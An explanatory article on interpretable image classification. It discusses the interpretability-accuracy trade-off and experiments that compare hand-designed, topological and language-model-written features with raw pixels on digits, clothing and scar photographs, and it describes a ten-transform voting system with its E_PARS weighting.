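A property that helps on average can still mislead on a particular image. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information for a single example can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better without the input. For example, if a 2 has a loop at its base, a model given only the loop count will assign most of its probability to 0, 6 and 9, and less to 2 than the 1/10 it would have assigned without any input.

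Properties can also reduce the number of training images a program needs. Suppose a program stores the most frequent digit for each combination of loops, endpoints and endpoint height. The ideal digits have six such combinations, so one labelled example of each completes the table. The program then reaches an accuracy of 6/10, and more examples cannot raise it. A classifier that learns from pixels will usually start with a lower accuracy, but it is not limited to 6/10.

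Learning theory describes the same effect more generally. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use a standard bound on the gap between a classifier's error on its m training examples and its true error. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most of the order of

√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a set of two-class classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is the number of inputs plus one, so it is 785 for the pixels of an MNIST image and 44 for the 43 flood-simulation numbers of Brociek and colleagues. A linear classifier on those 43 numbers needs about an eighteenth as many training images as one on the pixels for the same guarantee. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual reduction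 may be much smaller.

### The argument that interpretability costs accuracy

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, contrasted two cultures in statistics, one that models how the data arose and one that only tries to predict well. He favoured prediction, but wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" (quoted in Rudin's 2025 reply, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). Breiman called this conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees, which he had helped to develop, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

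A chart in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the idea widely familiar. It shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that it is fair to compare a tree-building method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

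Dziugaite and colleagues put the argument on a firmer footing. They don't try to define interpretability. They assume only that people can judge which classifiers in a set H are interpretable, and call these H_I. Because H_I is part of H, its best member cannot be more accurate than the best member of H. But a program trained on limited data rarely finds the best member. Its error has two parts:

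error = approximation error + estimation error

The *approximation error* is the error of the best classifier in the set, and the *estimation error* is the extra error from failing to find it. Restricting the choice to H_I cannot lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error. Accuracy can therefore fall, stay the same or rise. In the ideal example, the approximation error of the three properties is 40%, so a classifier that uses them can be more accurate than the pixel classifier only while the pixel classifier still gets more than 40% of digits wrong.

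Dziugaite and colleagues give two reasons why a restriction may help less than expected. One is that when a set contains an almost perfect classifier, as a set of large neural networks does for MNIST, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to d/m, which is much faster than √(d/m). Suppose one set has d = 785 and contains an almost perfect classifier, while another has d = 44 and does not. With 60,000 training images, and ignoring constants, d/m is 0.013 for the larger set and √(d/m) is 0.027 for the smaller. The larger set would then have both lower estimation error and lower approximation error.

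The other reason is that a readable rule can be hard to find. One example is a rule with three alternatives, each listing properties that must be present or absent. As the number of properties n grows, finding an accurate rule of this form becomes infeasible, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A program can feasibly learn the same classification as a list of conditions that must all hold, each referring to up to three properties. But there are (2n)³ possible conditions, or 8,000 for ten properties, and the list may be too long for anyone to follow.

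*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) still describes the loss of expressive power as a fundamental drawback of interpretable models. It often advises choosing the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the task, which avoids a loss of accuracy only if such a model exists.

### The argument that good models are plentiful

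In her 2018 paper, Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions. She writes that simple classifiers often perform about as well as complex ones on such data.

Her explanation uses another idea of Breiman's, the *Rashomon effect*. He named it after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes, and used the term for data that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as

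R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance. If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F in this set.

If the Rashomon set is large and simple models are scattered throughout F, the set probably contains some simple models. Semenova and colleagues calculate this for a simple class drawn at random from 100,000 models. If 1% of the models are good, 526 draws are enough to guarantee with 99% probability that the simple class performs nearly as well as the full 100,000. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 draws. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random.

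Their more realistic theorem replaces random choice with two conditions:

- The loss changes smoothly. If the predictions of two models differ by a distance r, their losses differ by at most K × r, for some constant K.
- Every model in the Rashomon set of the complex class has a model from the simple class within a small distance δ.

The Rashomon set then contains many simple models, at least as many as the largest number of its members that can all lie more than 2δ apart. They also perform similarly on training data and new data. The authors warn that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

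Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why large Rashomon sets might be common. Their explanation starts with noise, or randomness in the labels. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends on events that no database contains. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one example to the next. In a two-class problem, flipping 20% of the labels at random would raise an error rate of 1% to 20.6% and the variance of the loss from about 0.01 to 0.16. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a less reliable predictor of performance on new data. Developers notice this in validation and switch to simpler models. Among simpler models, a larger share performs close to the best. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this last step on 19 datasets.

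In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin adds that his idea of simplicity was too narrow. He was thinking of linear models and trees that a 1984 computer could build. Programs can now search for small trees that are close to the most accurate possible. She also recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, told Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

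But Rudin counts computer vision among the "non-noisy" problems, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She writes that complex neural networks dominate on these problems and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) claims more broadly that the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models. He reports language models that satisfy his interpretability constraints and perform as well as comparable opaque ones.

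### What changes when the properties are fixed

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) reduces the dispute to one condition. The trade-off arises when the set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set, contains no interpretable model. On the ideal digits, a pixel classifier can get every digit right. A classifier that uses only loops, endpoints and endpoint height must give the same answer for a 2 as for a 5, and its error rate is at least 40%. If the tolerance θ is below 0.4, the Rashomon set may contain millions of pixel classifiers, but it can't contain a classifier that uses only these three properties.

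The theorem of Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore doesn't apply, because the accurate models have no simple model nearby. Having many good models makes a simple one likely only if simple models are spread widely among the complex ones, and a fixed list of properties confines them to a small region. A longer list could change this, and one that separated all ten ideal digits would lose no accuracy. Whether a list loses accuracy depends on how well it distinguishes the classes, and we can tell little about that from the number of good pixel classifiers.

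The premise about noise also does not hold for the original images. The review by Northcutt and colleagues showed that very few MNIST test labels are in doubt, whereas Semenova, Chen and colleagues cite label noise of 8% to 38.5% in real-world datasets.

Once properties replace the image, however, the problem becomes noisy, because a digit with no loop and two endpoints may be any of five. The data are also now a table of a few meaningful features, which is where Rudin's argument is strongest. For the ideal digits, a table with six rows gets 6/10 right, and no neural network can do better with the same three properties. Her argument therefore supports using a small, readable model for the classification step, though such a model cannot recover information that the extraction step has discarded. Her argument also doesn't show that a small model is enough to interpret a transformed image.

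The opposing argument, from Dziugaite and colleagues, also rests on a weak premise, that the interpretable classifiers are a subset of the larger set. This is true if the larger set contains every function of the image, or networks flexible enough to count loops. It is often false when an experimenter trains the same small model once on pixels and once on a property. For example, logistic regression on pixels cannot compute even one term of the crossing number, so neither set contains the other. Theory then allows either input to perform better, and only an experiment can show which does.

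The more hopeful results for complex data come from systems that learn their interpretable parts. For images, Rudin's 2018 paper proposes networks that learn typical parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and compare new pictures with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fixes its set of concepts in advance but trains the network around them. Training can adjust how such systems detect a part until it helps with the task. A fixed transform cannot be adjusted this way, so if its threshold misses lopsided loops, it will miss them however many examples the classifier is trained on. But its definition of a loop stays the same, whereas training can shift a learned concept away from the meaning of its name.

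Fixed properties do suit another of Rudin's arguments, that people can improve a system they understand. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. If a digit recogniser counts only one loop in an 8, its developer can look for the blot or the threshold that caused the mistake. Such corrections can bring a classifier closer to the best performance its properties allow, but going beyond that requires a better list of properties.

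The loss from using fixed properties is also uneven. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, found that a system based mainly on interpretable rules raised the average cost of decisions by 9.1% compared with a black-box model. Most of the increase came from the less certain cases, and the rules added almost nothing to the cost of the more certain ones. Among the ideal digits, the whole loss falls on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. A system could classify 0, 4, 6, 8 and 9 by their properties and use the pixels for the rest. It would then make no mistakes, but the named properties would only partly explain its decisions for half of the digits.

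## Experiments that compare properties with raw pixels

Researchers have to train a small classifier on properties and on pixels separately to find out which works better, because they cannot tell from theory alone. Few published experiments change only the input. Many researchers wanted a better recogniser, so they changed the input and the classifier together.

### Hand-designed properties at Bell Labs

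*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (1988), by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, describes a system for reading ZIP codes built at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The group had about 10,000 digits from real US envelopes. Postal Service contractors had already binarised the images and separated the digits.

The program scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-32-pixel rectangle, removed its slant and thinned its strokes to a skeleton. It then searched the skeleton with 49 templates, each a 7-by-7 grid. In each template, some cells should contain ink, some must not, and the rest don't matter. One template finds the right-hand end of a horizontal stroke. The cells that should contain ink are at its centre, surrounded by a horseshoe of cells that must not, so the template matches a stroke only at its end.

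The program tried each template at every position in the image. The templates for thinning worked the same way. For these, ink in a wanted cell added 1 to the score, ink in a forbidden cell subtracted 5, and the template responded wherever the total exceeded a threshold.

Each template produced a *feature map*, an image showing where its property occurs. The program merged related maps, such as those for right-hand stroke ends or long curved strokes, leaving 18. It then reduced each map to a grid of 3 by 5 cells, because the exact position of a stroke end matters little. Each digit became 270 numbers (18 maps × 15 cells), each with a plain meaning such as "a right-hand stroke end near the upper left".

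Denker and colleagues compared three classifiers on these numbers. Nearest neighbours and a related method, Parzen windows, compare a new digit with stored training examples. The third classifier, a neural network with 40 hidden units, performed best. It misclassified about 6% of the digits. When it could reject 14% of them as unreadable, it misclassified 1% of the rest.

To check whether the preprocessing was worthwhile, they also trained all three classifiers on bitmaps of 256 black or white pixels, without thinning or templates. Every classifier made at least five times as many errors on the bitmaps as on the properties.

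This experiment held the classifiers fixed, so it is good evidence that the properties helped them. The size of the advantage is less certain, because part of it may be due to a poor version of the raw input. Five times 6% would mean an error rate of at least 30% for the network on bitmaps, whereas nearest-neighbour methods get about 3% of MNIST digits wrong from their pixels. The bitmaps were also coarser than the 640-pixel images that the templates searched.

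### Learned filters reverse the result

A year later, several of the same researchers dropped the skeleton and the hand-designed templates. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues gave a neural network the digit images themselves, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. The input again had 256 values, but they were now shades of grey.

The first layer of the convolutional network slid four filters of 5 by 5 pixels across the image to produce four feature maps. The next layer averaged each block of 2 by 2 values, which halved the resolution. Two more layers repeated these steps with 12 maps, and the output layer had ten units, one for each digit.

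The 1988 system had used the same two steps, searching the whole image for small patterns and then reducing the precision with which their positions were recorded. Denker and colleagues had designed their templates by hand, while Le Cun and colleagues learned their filters from the training set.

The two systems performed as follows:

| | Hand-designed properties, 1988 | Images, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
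| Error rate with no rejections | about 6% | 3.4% on handwritten and printed digits together |
| Share of handwritten digits rejected to reach 1% error | 14% | 9% |

The test sets differed, so the error rates in the first row are not directly comparable. The 1989 test set contained 2,007 handwritten digits and 700 printed ones. Every error was on a handwritten digit, so the error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6%. The handwritten digits came from a larger collection that included the 1988 digits. Le Cun and colleagues set their rejection thresholds on the test set itself, which makes the 9% look somewhat better than it would on new digits.

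The classifier changed along with the input, so the figures do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using the properties. They do show that hand-designed properties were no longer necessary for good accuracy. The 1988 network had to learn separately what a stroke end looks like at each position in a bitmap. In a convolutional network, all positions in a map share the same weights, so one learned filter works everywhere. Because of this sharing, the new network's 98,442 connections used only 2,578 independent parameters. The network could extract from the pixels what the older classifiers had needed templates to find.

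The convolutional network still contained human knowledge about shapes, which Le Cun and colleagues had built into the arrangement of its connections. They argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have had far too many free parameters to generalise correctly. But knowledge in this form does not give the user reasons for the network's classifications. A learned filter may respond to stroke ends, slanted edges or a mixture that has no name, and the training does not favour filters for properties that people can name.

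### Sweeping a digit for pieces and loops

Other researchers kept the named properties and recorded more about them. The sweeps that Adcock and colleagues used to tell a 6 from a 9 are an example of *persistent homology*, a method from topology that tracks pieces and loops through a gradual process.

Before it was thinned by hand above, the small 6 had ink in seven rows. In a sweep from the top, one piece appears in the first of these rows and lasts to the end. The loop appears only when the seventh row closes it. If the image is turned upside down to make a 9, the loop closes in the fourth row.

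Pieces can also merge, and the program then ends the record of one of them. An open 4, for example, starts as two pieces, the tops of its two upright strokes, which join at the crossbar. A loop ends when its inside fills in. In this kind of sweep, that happens only after the last row, when the program adds the background. The result is a *barcode*, a list of bars that each run from the step where a piece or loop appears to the step where it disappears.

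Adcock and colleagues took this type of sweep from earlier work on hand-drawn letters. Their accuracy was about 88% with 1,000 MNIST digits, close to its final value with 5,000, and about 92% with 10,000. They did not train a classifier on the pixels because they wanted only to illustrate the method, so we cannot tell from their figures whether using the properties lowers accuracy.

They did make a controlled comparison of two sets of properties, on scans of 108 liver lesions of three kinds. A support vector machine classified 65.7% of the lesions correctly using barcodes based on brightness alone, and 81.5% when the barcodes also took account of each pixel's distance from the edge of the lesion. As with the digits, including the location of features improved accuracy a lot.

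### Topological features against pixels

Garin and Tauzin (2019), in *A Topological "Reading" Lesson*, compared such features with raw pixels. Their program added a digit's ink in straight sweeps, in circles spreading from a chosen point, and in order of how many ink pixels lie near each pixel. It produced 728 numbers for each digit. Many were almost duplicates, and removing them left 84.

Most of the useful numbers were *persistent entropies*, which measure how evenly a barcode's total length is spread over its bars:

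PE = −Σ (lᵢ / L) · log₂(lᵢ / L)

Here lᵢ is the length of bar i and L is the total length of the bars. A barcode with one bar has an entropy of 0, and one with two equal bars has an entropy of 1. If the two bars have lengths 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.81.

Garin and Tauzin used a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that are each grown from a random sample of the training data and vote on the class. They trained a forest of 10,000 trees on pixels and another on topological features, adding the inputs in order of importance. The pixel forest reached 96.3% accuracy with its 112 most important pixels and stayed at that level with more. The topological forest reached a similar accuracy with 28 features.

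Only the input changed in this experiment, and using the properties instead of raw pixels barely reduced accuracy. The result applies to random forests, which are much less accurate than convolutional networks on MNIST with either input. The eight most important features were all persistent entropies, seven for pieces and one for loops. These are harder to understand than a loop count and, like the flood measurements of Brociek and colleagues, hard to check by eye.

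The errors are easier to understand. The program classified one 9 as a 4 because its loop was not closed. It classified a 7 as a 3 because the sweep from the left met three separate pieces of ink, although a person would recognise the 7 by its sharp angles. Garin and Tauzin concluded that topological features are difficult to use alone when a character lacks its expected shape. They suggested binarising each image at several thresholds to detect loops more reliably.

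In *Image Classification Using Combination of Topological Features and Neural Networks*, Lima, Giraldi and Miranda Junior (2023) made a similar comparison with neural networks and only 5,000 training digits. They described each barcode by its *Betti curve*, which gives the number of pieces or loops at each step. For an open 4 swept from the top, the curve for pieces starts at two and drops to one at the crossbar. Their small network had one hidden layer of 128 units.

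| Input | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | small | 94.2% |
| Loops | small | 48.4% |
| Pieces | small | 94.3% |
| Pieces and loops | small | 96.4% |
| Pixels, pieces and loops | two small networks joined | 94.7% |
| Pixels | convolutional | 98.8% |
| Pixels, pieces and loops | convolutional and small networks joined | 97.9% |

The small network made over a third fewer errors when its input was pieces and loops instead of pixels. The comparison is not quite even, because the topological input was larger than the image. The program ran 18 processes on each digit and recorded 75 steps of each for both pieces and loops, giving 2,700 numbers compared with the image's 784 pixels. The network's first layer therefore had more than three times as many weights.

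The loop curves alone gave 48.4% accuracy. This is more than the 30% possible from the number of loops alone on the ideal digits, because the curves also record where loops close. Adding the pixels to the topological input made the small network's result worse, although the combined input holds at least as much information.

The convolutional network did better on pixels than any of the small networks did on properties, and adding the properties did not improve it. As at Bell Labs, the properties helped a classifier that could not detect local shapes on its own, but not a network that learned its own filters.

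### Properties written by language models

People designed the templates and sweeps in all these experiments. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (October 2025), Poesia and Sampaio instead had language models write the properties as short Python functions, each of which takes an image and returns one number. Poesia and Sampaio call the resulting classifiers LeaPR models and build them with either of two algorithms.

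*Features FunSearch*, or F2, looks for features that are useful across the whole dataset. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a random forest on all the features written so far, and calculate how important each one is to the forest.
2. Show the language model the code and scores of the most important features, along with a random selection of the others.
3. Ask the model for ten new features and add them to the collection.

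The program rescores every feature in each round. If it scored features only by how much they improved the forest when they were added, the early ones would have an unfair advantage, because a poor forest is easier to improve.

*Dynamic ID3* (D-ID3), named after ID3, a classic method for growing decision trees, looks for features that separate particular groups of images. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf, an end point where the tree assigns a class. In each round, it chooses the leaf with the most misclassified training images. It gives the language model the tests that lead to that leaf and the labels of some of the images there, such as 9, 6, 7, 4 and 4. The model then writes new features for that group. D-ID3 tries these and the features written earlier on the same branch, then splits the leaf in two using the feature and threshold that best separate the classes.

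Both algorithms can produce up to 1,000 features. The program then trains a 500-tree random forest on them. The language model gets no example digits, so it has to rely on its general knowledge of what digits look like.

One D-ID3 leaf contained mainly 8s and 5s. For this leaf, GPT-5 mini wrote a function that counts endpoints, with the comment that loops such as 0 and 8 have few endpoints while open strokes such as 5 have some. The function separated the leaf's images better than any other candidate.

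However, the function may not count what its name suggests. It is described as counting ink pixels with exactly one ink neighbour, with no mention of thinning. This test finds stroke ends once the strokes are thinned to a skeleton, but the end of a stroke two pixels wide has no such pixel. In the small 6, the count is zero before thinning and one afterwards. On the thicker strokes of MNIST, the function may mostly count thin tips and stray pixels. These could still be more common in 5s than in 8s, in which case the feature would help to distinguish the two digits even though its explanation was wrong.

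Poesia and Sampaio tested both algorithms on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini from 2024 and GPT-5 mini from 2025. For comparison, they trained two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2, and a random forest on raw pixels.

| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Forest on features from F2, GPT-4o mini | 89.26% | 80.26% |
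| Forest on features from F2, GPT-5 mini | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| Forest on features from D-ID3, GPT-4o mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |
| Forest on features from D-ID3, GPT-5 mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| Forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 98.8% | 90.94% |

The comparison between the forests comes closest to isolating the effect of the input. On 10,000 MNIST test images, the forest trained on the best set of features made 309 errors and the forest trained on pixels made 440. On Fashion-MNIST, the best set made only 22 fewer errors than pixels, a difference that could easily be chance. The other three sets of features did worse than pixels on both datasets.

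The choice of features thus made a larger difference than the choice between features and pixels. With the same type of forest, accuracy on MNIST differed by 7.65 percentage points between the best and worst features. The better algorithm and the newer language model both helped, so stronger models may write better features. But ResNet-50 made only 129 errors on MNIST, less than half as many as the best forest. One possible reason, according to Poesia and Sampaio, is that each of their functions starts from the original image and cannot build on other features the way the later layers of a neural network do.

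The same method helped much more in chess, where the task was to estimate each side's chance of winning. Moves chosen by a forest trained on the raw contents of the 64 squares matched those of the leading chess program 14.5% of the time, against 11.4% for random moves. With features from D-ID3 and GPT-5 mini, the figure rose to 33.5%. A single square gives almost no information about who is winning, whereas a single MNIST pixel can be informative because every digit is centred and scaled to the same size. Ink in the exact centre, for example, makes a 0 unlikely. Forests therefore do unusually well on MNIST pixels, which leaves less room for properties to help.

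### A thousand readable features in 500 trees

Every LeaPR feature has a one-line description, and anyone who knows Python can check its code. The classifier's decision is much harder to follow, because each of the 500 trees can apply up to 50 tests in a row, and one digit may go through up to 25,000 tests before the trees vote. A person can understand any one of these tests, but not how they combine to classify the digit as a 4.

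Many of the features also say little about shape. In one D-ID3 run, the path to a leaf consisted of these tests:

- The ratio of edge pixels to all pixels is above 0.344.
- The centre of the image has more than 72.865% of the total brightness.
- The ratio of vertical to horizontal gradients is above 0.805.

All three are measurable, but nobody would cite them to explain why a digit is a 4. The description of the first is also inaccurate. Its code counts horizontal and vertical changes in brightness separately and adds the counts, so it can count the same pixel twice.

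Poesia and Sampaio explained individual decisions with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a model's output among its inputs. They used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. A forest trained on F2 features correctly classified every land bird against a land background, but only 84% of those against water. For one of the mistakes, two of the three most influential features were measures of vegetation. Because the features had names, it was easy to see that the forest had relied on the scenery.

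This is an advantage over a heat map, which would only have marked the background. But the list gives three features out of hundreds, and none of them dominated the decision. The named features make the post hoc explanation more informative without making the forest itself explainable by construction.

A language model can also write a classifier small enough to read. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a model write one rule at a time from a sample of at most 100 examples. After each rule, the program gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far do not explain. On tabular data, the classifiers had a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the settings, and only the rules that match a case affect its result.

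With 1,200 training examples, these classifiers had an average error rate of 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional program that searched for rules in samples of the same size. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on tables and text but not on images, so it is unclear how much accuracy a digit recogniser made of ten such rules would lose.

### Scar photographs and small training sets

Learning theory suggests that properties should help most when training images are scarce. MNIST has 60,000, but a medical collection may have only a few dozen. Two 2026 studies tested properties on photographs of keloids and hypertrophic scars, which are raised scars that can look alike but need different treatment. A keloid grows beyond the original wound, while a hypertrophic scar stays within it.

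In *When LLMs Analyze Scars*, Wang and Ye (2026) had only 40 photographs, 20 of each of two kinds of scar. They asked GPT-4 to write code that measures properties doctors use, such as how much redder the scar is than the skin around it. Several were geometric. *Solidity*, for example, is the area of the scar divided by the area of its convex hull, and it falls when the scar spreads irregularly. A random forest then classified the scars from these measurements.

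The forest was right 73% of the time. ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, was right 61% of the time. Removing the geometric properties lowered the forest's accuracy to 64%, a larger drop than removing any other group of properties caused.

These differences are weak evidence because there were so few photographs. Each test group contained eight images, so one image changed a group's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The forest's accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points across groups. In another test, features that Wang and Ye describe as random reached 69%, only one or two fewer correct answers out of 40 than the medical properties gave.

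Wang and Ye's next study, *ScaFE* (2026), was much stronger. It used 600 photographs of 600 patients, 200 from each of three hospitals. They developed the classifier on photographs from two hospitals and tested it on those from the third, repeating this until each hospital had served as the test.

This time the language model, GPT-4.1, searched the medical literature and had to give a source for every property. It wrote four programs in each of three rounds. Between rounds it received error messages, summary results and the importance of each property, but no photographs. A random forest of 500 trees again made the final decision.

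The results are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of keloids and of hypertrophic scars that the classifier gets right:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forest on properties written by GPT-4.1 | 81.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text | 71.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 65.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 64.2% |
| Forest on conventional hand-designed properties | 61.3% |

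The lead over BiomedCLIP was between 9.5 and 10.5 points at every hospital. The 95% confidence interval was 7.2 to 12.8 points, but with only three hospitals it does not show how much the lead would vary at others. Wang and Ye also tested features from a network with random weights. These scored 51.2%, close to chance, so the larger study does not have the problem that weakened the first one.

The neural networks differ from the forest in both input and classifier, and neither study trained a forest on raw pixels. The result therefore shows that a complete system based on named properties can beat strong image networks, but not how much of the lead is due to the properties. Two other results suggest that the properties matter a great deal. A forest trained on conventional measurements of colour, texture and shape came last, almost 20 points behind the forest trained on the new properties.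 When Wang and Ye kept the new properties but replaced the forest with XGBoost, another tree-based method, balanced accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Properties written in a single round gave 73.8%, and those the language model wrote using feedback that belonged to other programs gave 72.9%. A list of properties that merely sound medically sensible was therefore only slightly better than BiomedCLIP, and most of the lead came from testing the properties on labelled photographs and revising them.

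Wang and Ye then repeated the whole procedure with fewer photographs. With about 40 for development, the properties gave 72.0%, close to the figure from their first study, and were 11.8 points ahead of the best network. With all 400 they were still 10.0 points ahead, but 400 photographs is a small training set compared with the almost 10,000 digits used to train the convolutional network at Bell Labs.

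## How a voting system of ten properties decides and explains

Whitten and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University developed a system that makes its final decision by a vote among eleven classifiers. A person can recount that vote with a calculator, but can't follow the hundreds of trees in the random forests from the scar studies. The group published the basic design in 2021 and a further version in 2023. Their 2024 paper on handwritten characters added the eleventh classifier, a new way of weighting the votes, and a score for how explainable each decision is.

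### Ten transforms and an eleventh vote

The system applies ten property transforms to each image:

| Name in the explanation | What the transform shows | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | the skeleton | stroke |
| Circle | circles found by the Hough transform | circle |
| Ellipse | ellipses found by the Hough transform | circle |
| Ellipse-circle | circles and ellipses together | circle |
| Crossing | points where lines intersect | crossing |
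| Endpoint | points where a line stops | endpoint |
| Enclosed region | the result of a flood fill | enclosed region |
| Convex hull | the hull around the ink | enclosed region |
| Line | straight lines found by the Hough transform | line |
| Corner | corners found by the Harris detector | corner |

The last column follows Whitten's Case Western Reserve University talk of March 2025. The column lists only seven different properties because three transforms look for circles or ellipses and two deal with enclosed regions, but all ten transforms count separately in the vote.

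A transform and its classifier together form a *flow*. To build the system, the developers do the following:

1. They apply each transform to every training image, which gives ten altered copies of the training set.
2. They train a separate classifier on each copy.
3. They train one more classifier on the original images. This is the *unexplained flow*, which has no transform and no named property.
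4. They record how well each classifier recognises each class in the training set.

For each new image, every flow votes for one class. In the 2024 examples, the classifiers output a class without a probability, so a classifier that scores S and 5 almost equally still casts a full vote for whichever is slightly ahead.

The developers included the unexplained flow because the named flows were less accurate without it. It usually recognises characters well, but its vote comes with no reason that a person could check.

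### Counting the votes

The *effectiveness* E(j,d) is the weight of flow j's vote for class d. It comes from the training record, so the endpoint flow can have a high weight when it votes for 4 and a low one when it votes for S. For the 47 classes of EMNIST Balanced, the eleven flows need a table of 517 weights. The weights stay the same for every new image, so a vote for S from the endpoint flow counts equally whether the S is neat or barely legible.

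The system adds up the weights for each class:

W(d) = Σ E(j,d), over all flows j that voted for d

The *confidence* in a class is its share of the total weight, and the class with the highest confidence wins:

C(d) = W(d) / Σ W(k), over all classes k that received a vote

The *explainability score* is the share of a class's weight that came from flows with a named property:

Ex(d) = Σ E(j,d) · X(j) / Σ E(j,d), over all flows j that voted for d

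Here X(j) is 1 for a named flow and 0 for the unexplained flow. If named flows contribute 0.6 to a class's weight and the unexplained flow contributes 0.2, the explainability score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

### How good is a flow at one class?

To measure effectiveness for the class "1", the system treats every other character as "not 1". Each training image then falls into one of four groups. A *true positive* (TP) is a 1 that the flow classifies as a 1, and a *false negative* (FN) is a 1 that it classifies as something else. A *false positive* (FP) is another character that the flow classifies as a 1, and a *true negative* (TN) is another character that it doesn't classify as a 1.

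Four standard measures combine these counts. The last column gives their values for the enclosed-region flow on EMNIST:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for the class "1" | Enclosed-region flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of the flow's votes for "1" that are right | 3.2% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | share of all images correctly sorted into "1" and "not 1" | 36.2% |
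| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of the 1s that the flow finds | 99.96% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of the other characters that it doesn't call a 1 | 34.8% |

This flow finds almost every 1 because it votes "1" for 66% of all training images. The transform is probably the cause. About 30 of the 47 classes, or 64%, normally have no loop, so a flood fill finds nothing in them and their transformed images contain little to tell them apart. The classifier still has to choose a class and seems to choose "1" for most of these images, so a "1" vote shows little more than that the flood fill found no loop.

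Earlier versions of the system used recall as the measure of effectiveness, which gave this vote almost the highest possible weight. Whitten and colleagues found an even clearer case on MNIST, a flow called "skeleton fill" that voted "1" for every training image. Its recall for 1 was 100%, though only 11.2% of its votes were right. Whitten and colleagues left this flow out of the system.

Accuracy has a different weakness because it can be high even for a flow that never recognises a rare class. Only one in 47 images is an S, so a flow that never voted S would correctly sort 97.9% of images into "S" and "not S". The corner flow finds about half of the S's, but about half of its votes for S are wrong, so its accuracy for S is also 97.9%.

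Whitten and colleagues therefore combined the four measures:

E_PARS = precision × accuracy × recall × specificity

The name E_PARS comes from the initials of the four measures. A flow's weight is their product, so it is high only when all four are high, and zero if any one is zero. For the enclosed-region flow and the class "1", E_PARS is 0.032 × 0.362 × 1.000 × 0.348, or about 0.004. The stroke flow's weight for S is 0.834, slightly less than its recall of 0.923.

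Whitten and colleagues chose this formula by experiment rather than deriving it from theory. Of the 14 measures they tried as weights, E_PARS gave the highest overall accuracy or came within a tenth of a percentage point of it. Precision alone also did well, which surprised them. It should do well because it measures how often a flow's votes for a class are right, which is what matters once the flow has voted. Recall instead measures how often the flow votes for a class when that class is correct.

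They also suspect that E_PARS may work less well on larger datasets. The number of classes can affect it, because with 47 classes, accuracy and specificity are close to 1 for most flows, which makes E_PARS little more than precision times recall. The number of images by itself cannot matter, since doubling all four counts leaves each measure unchanged.

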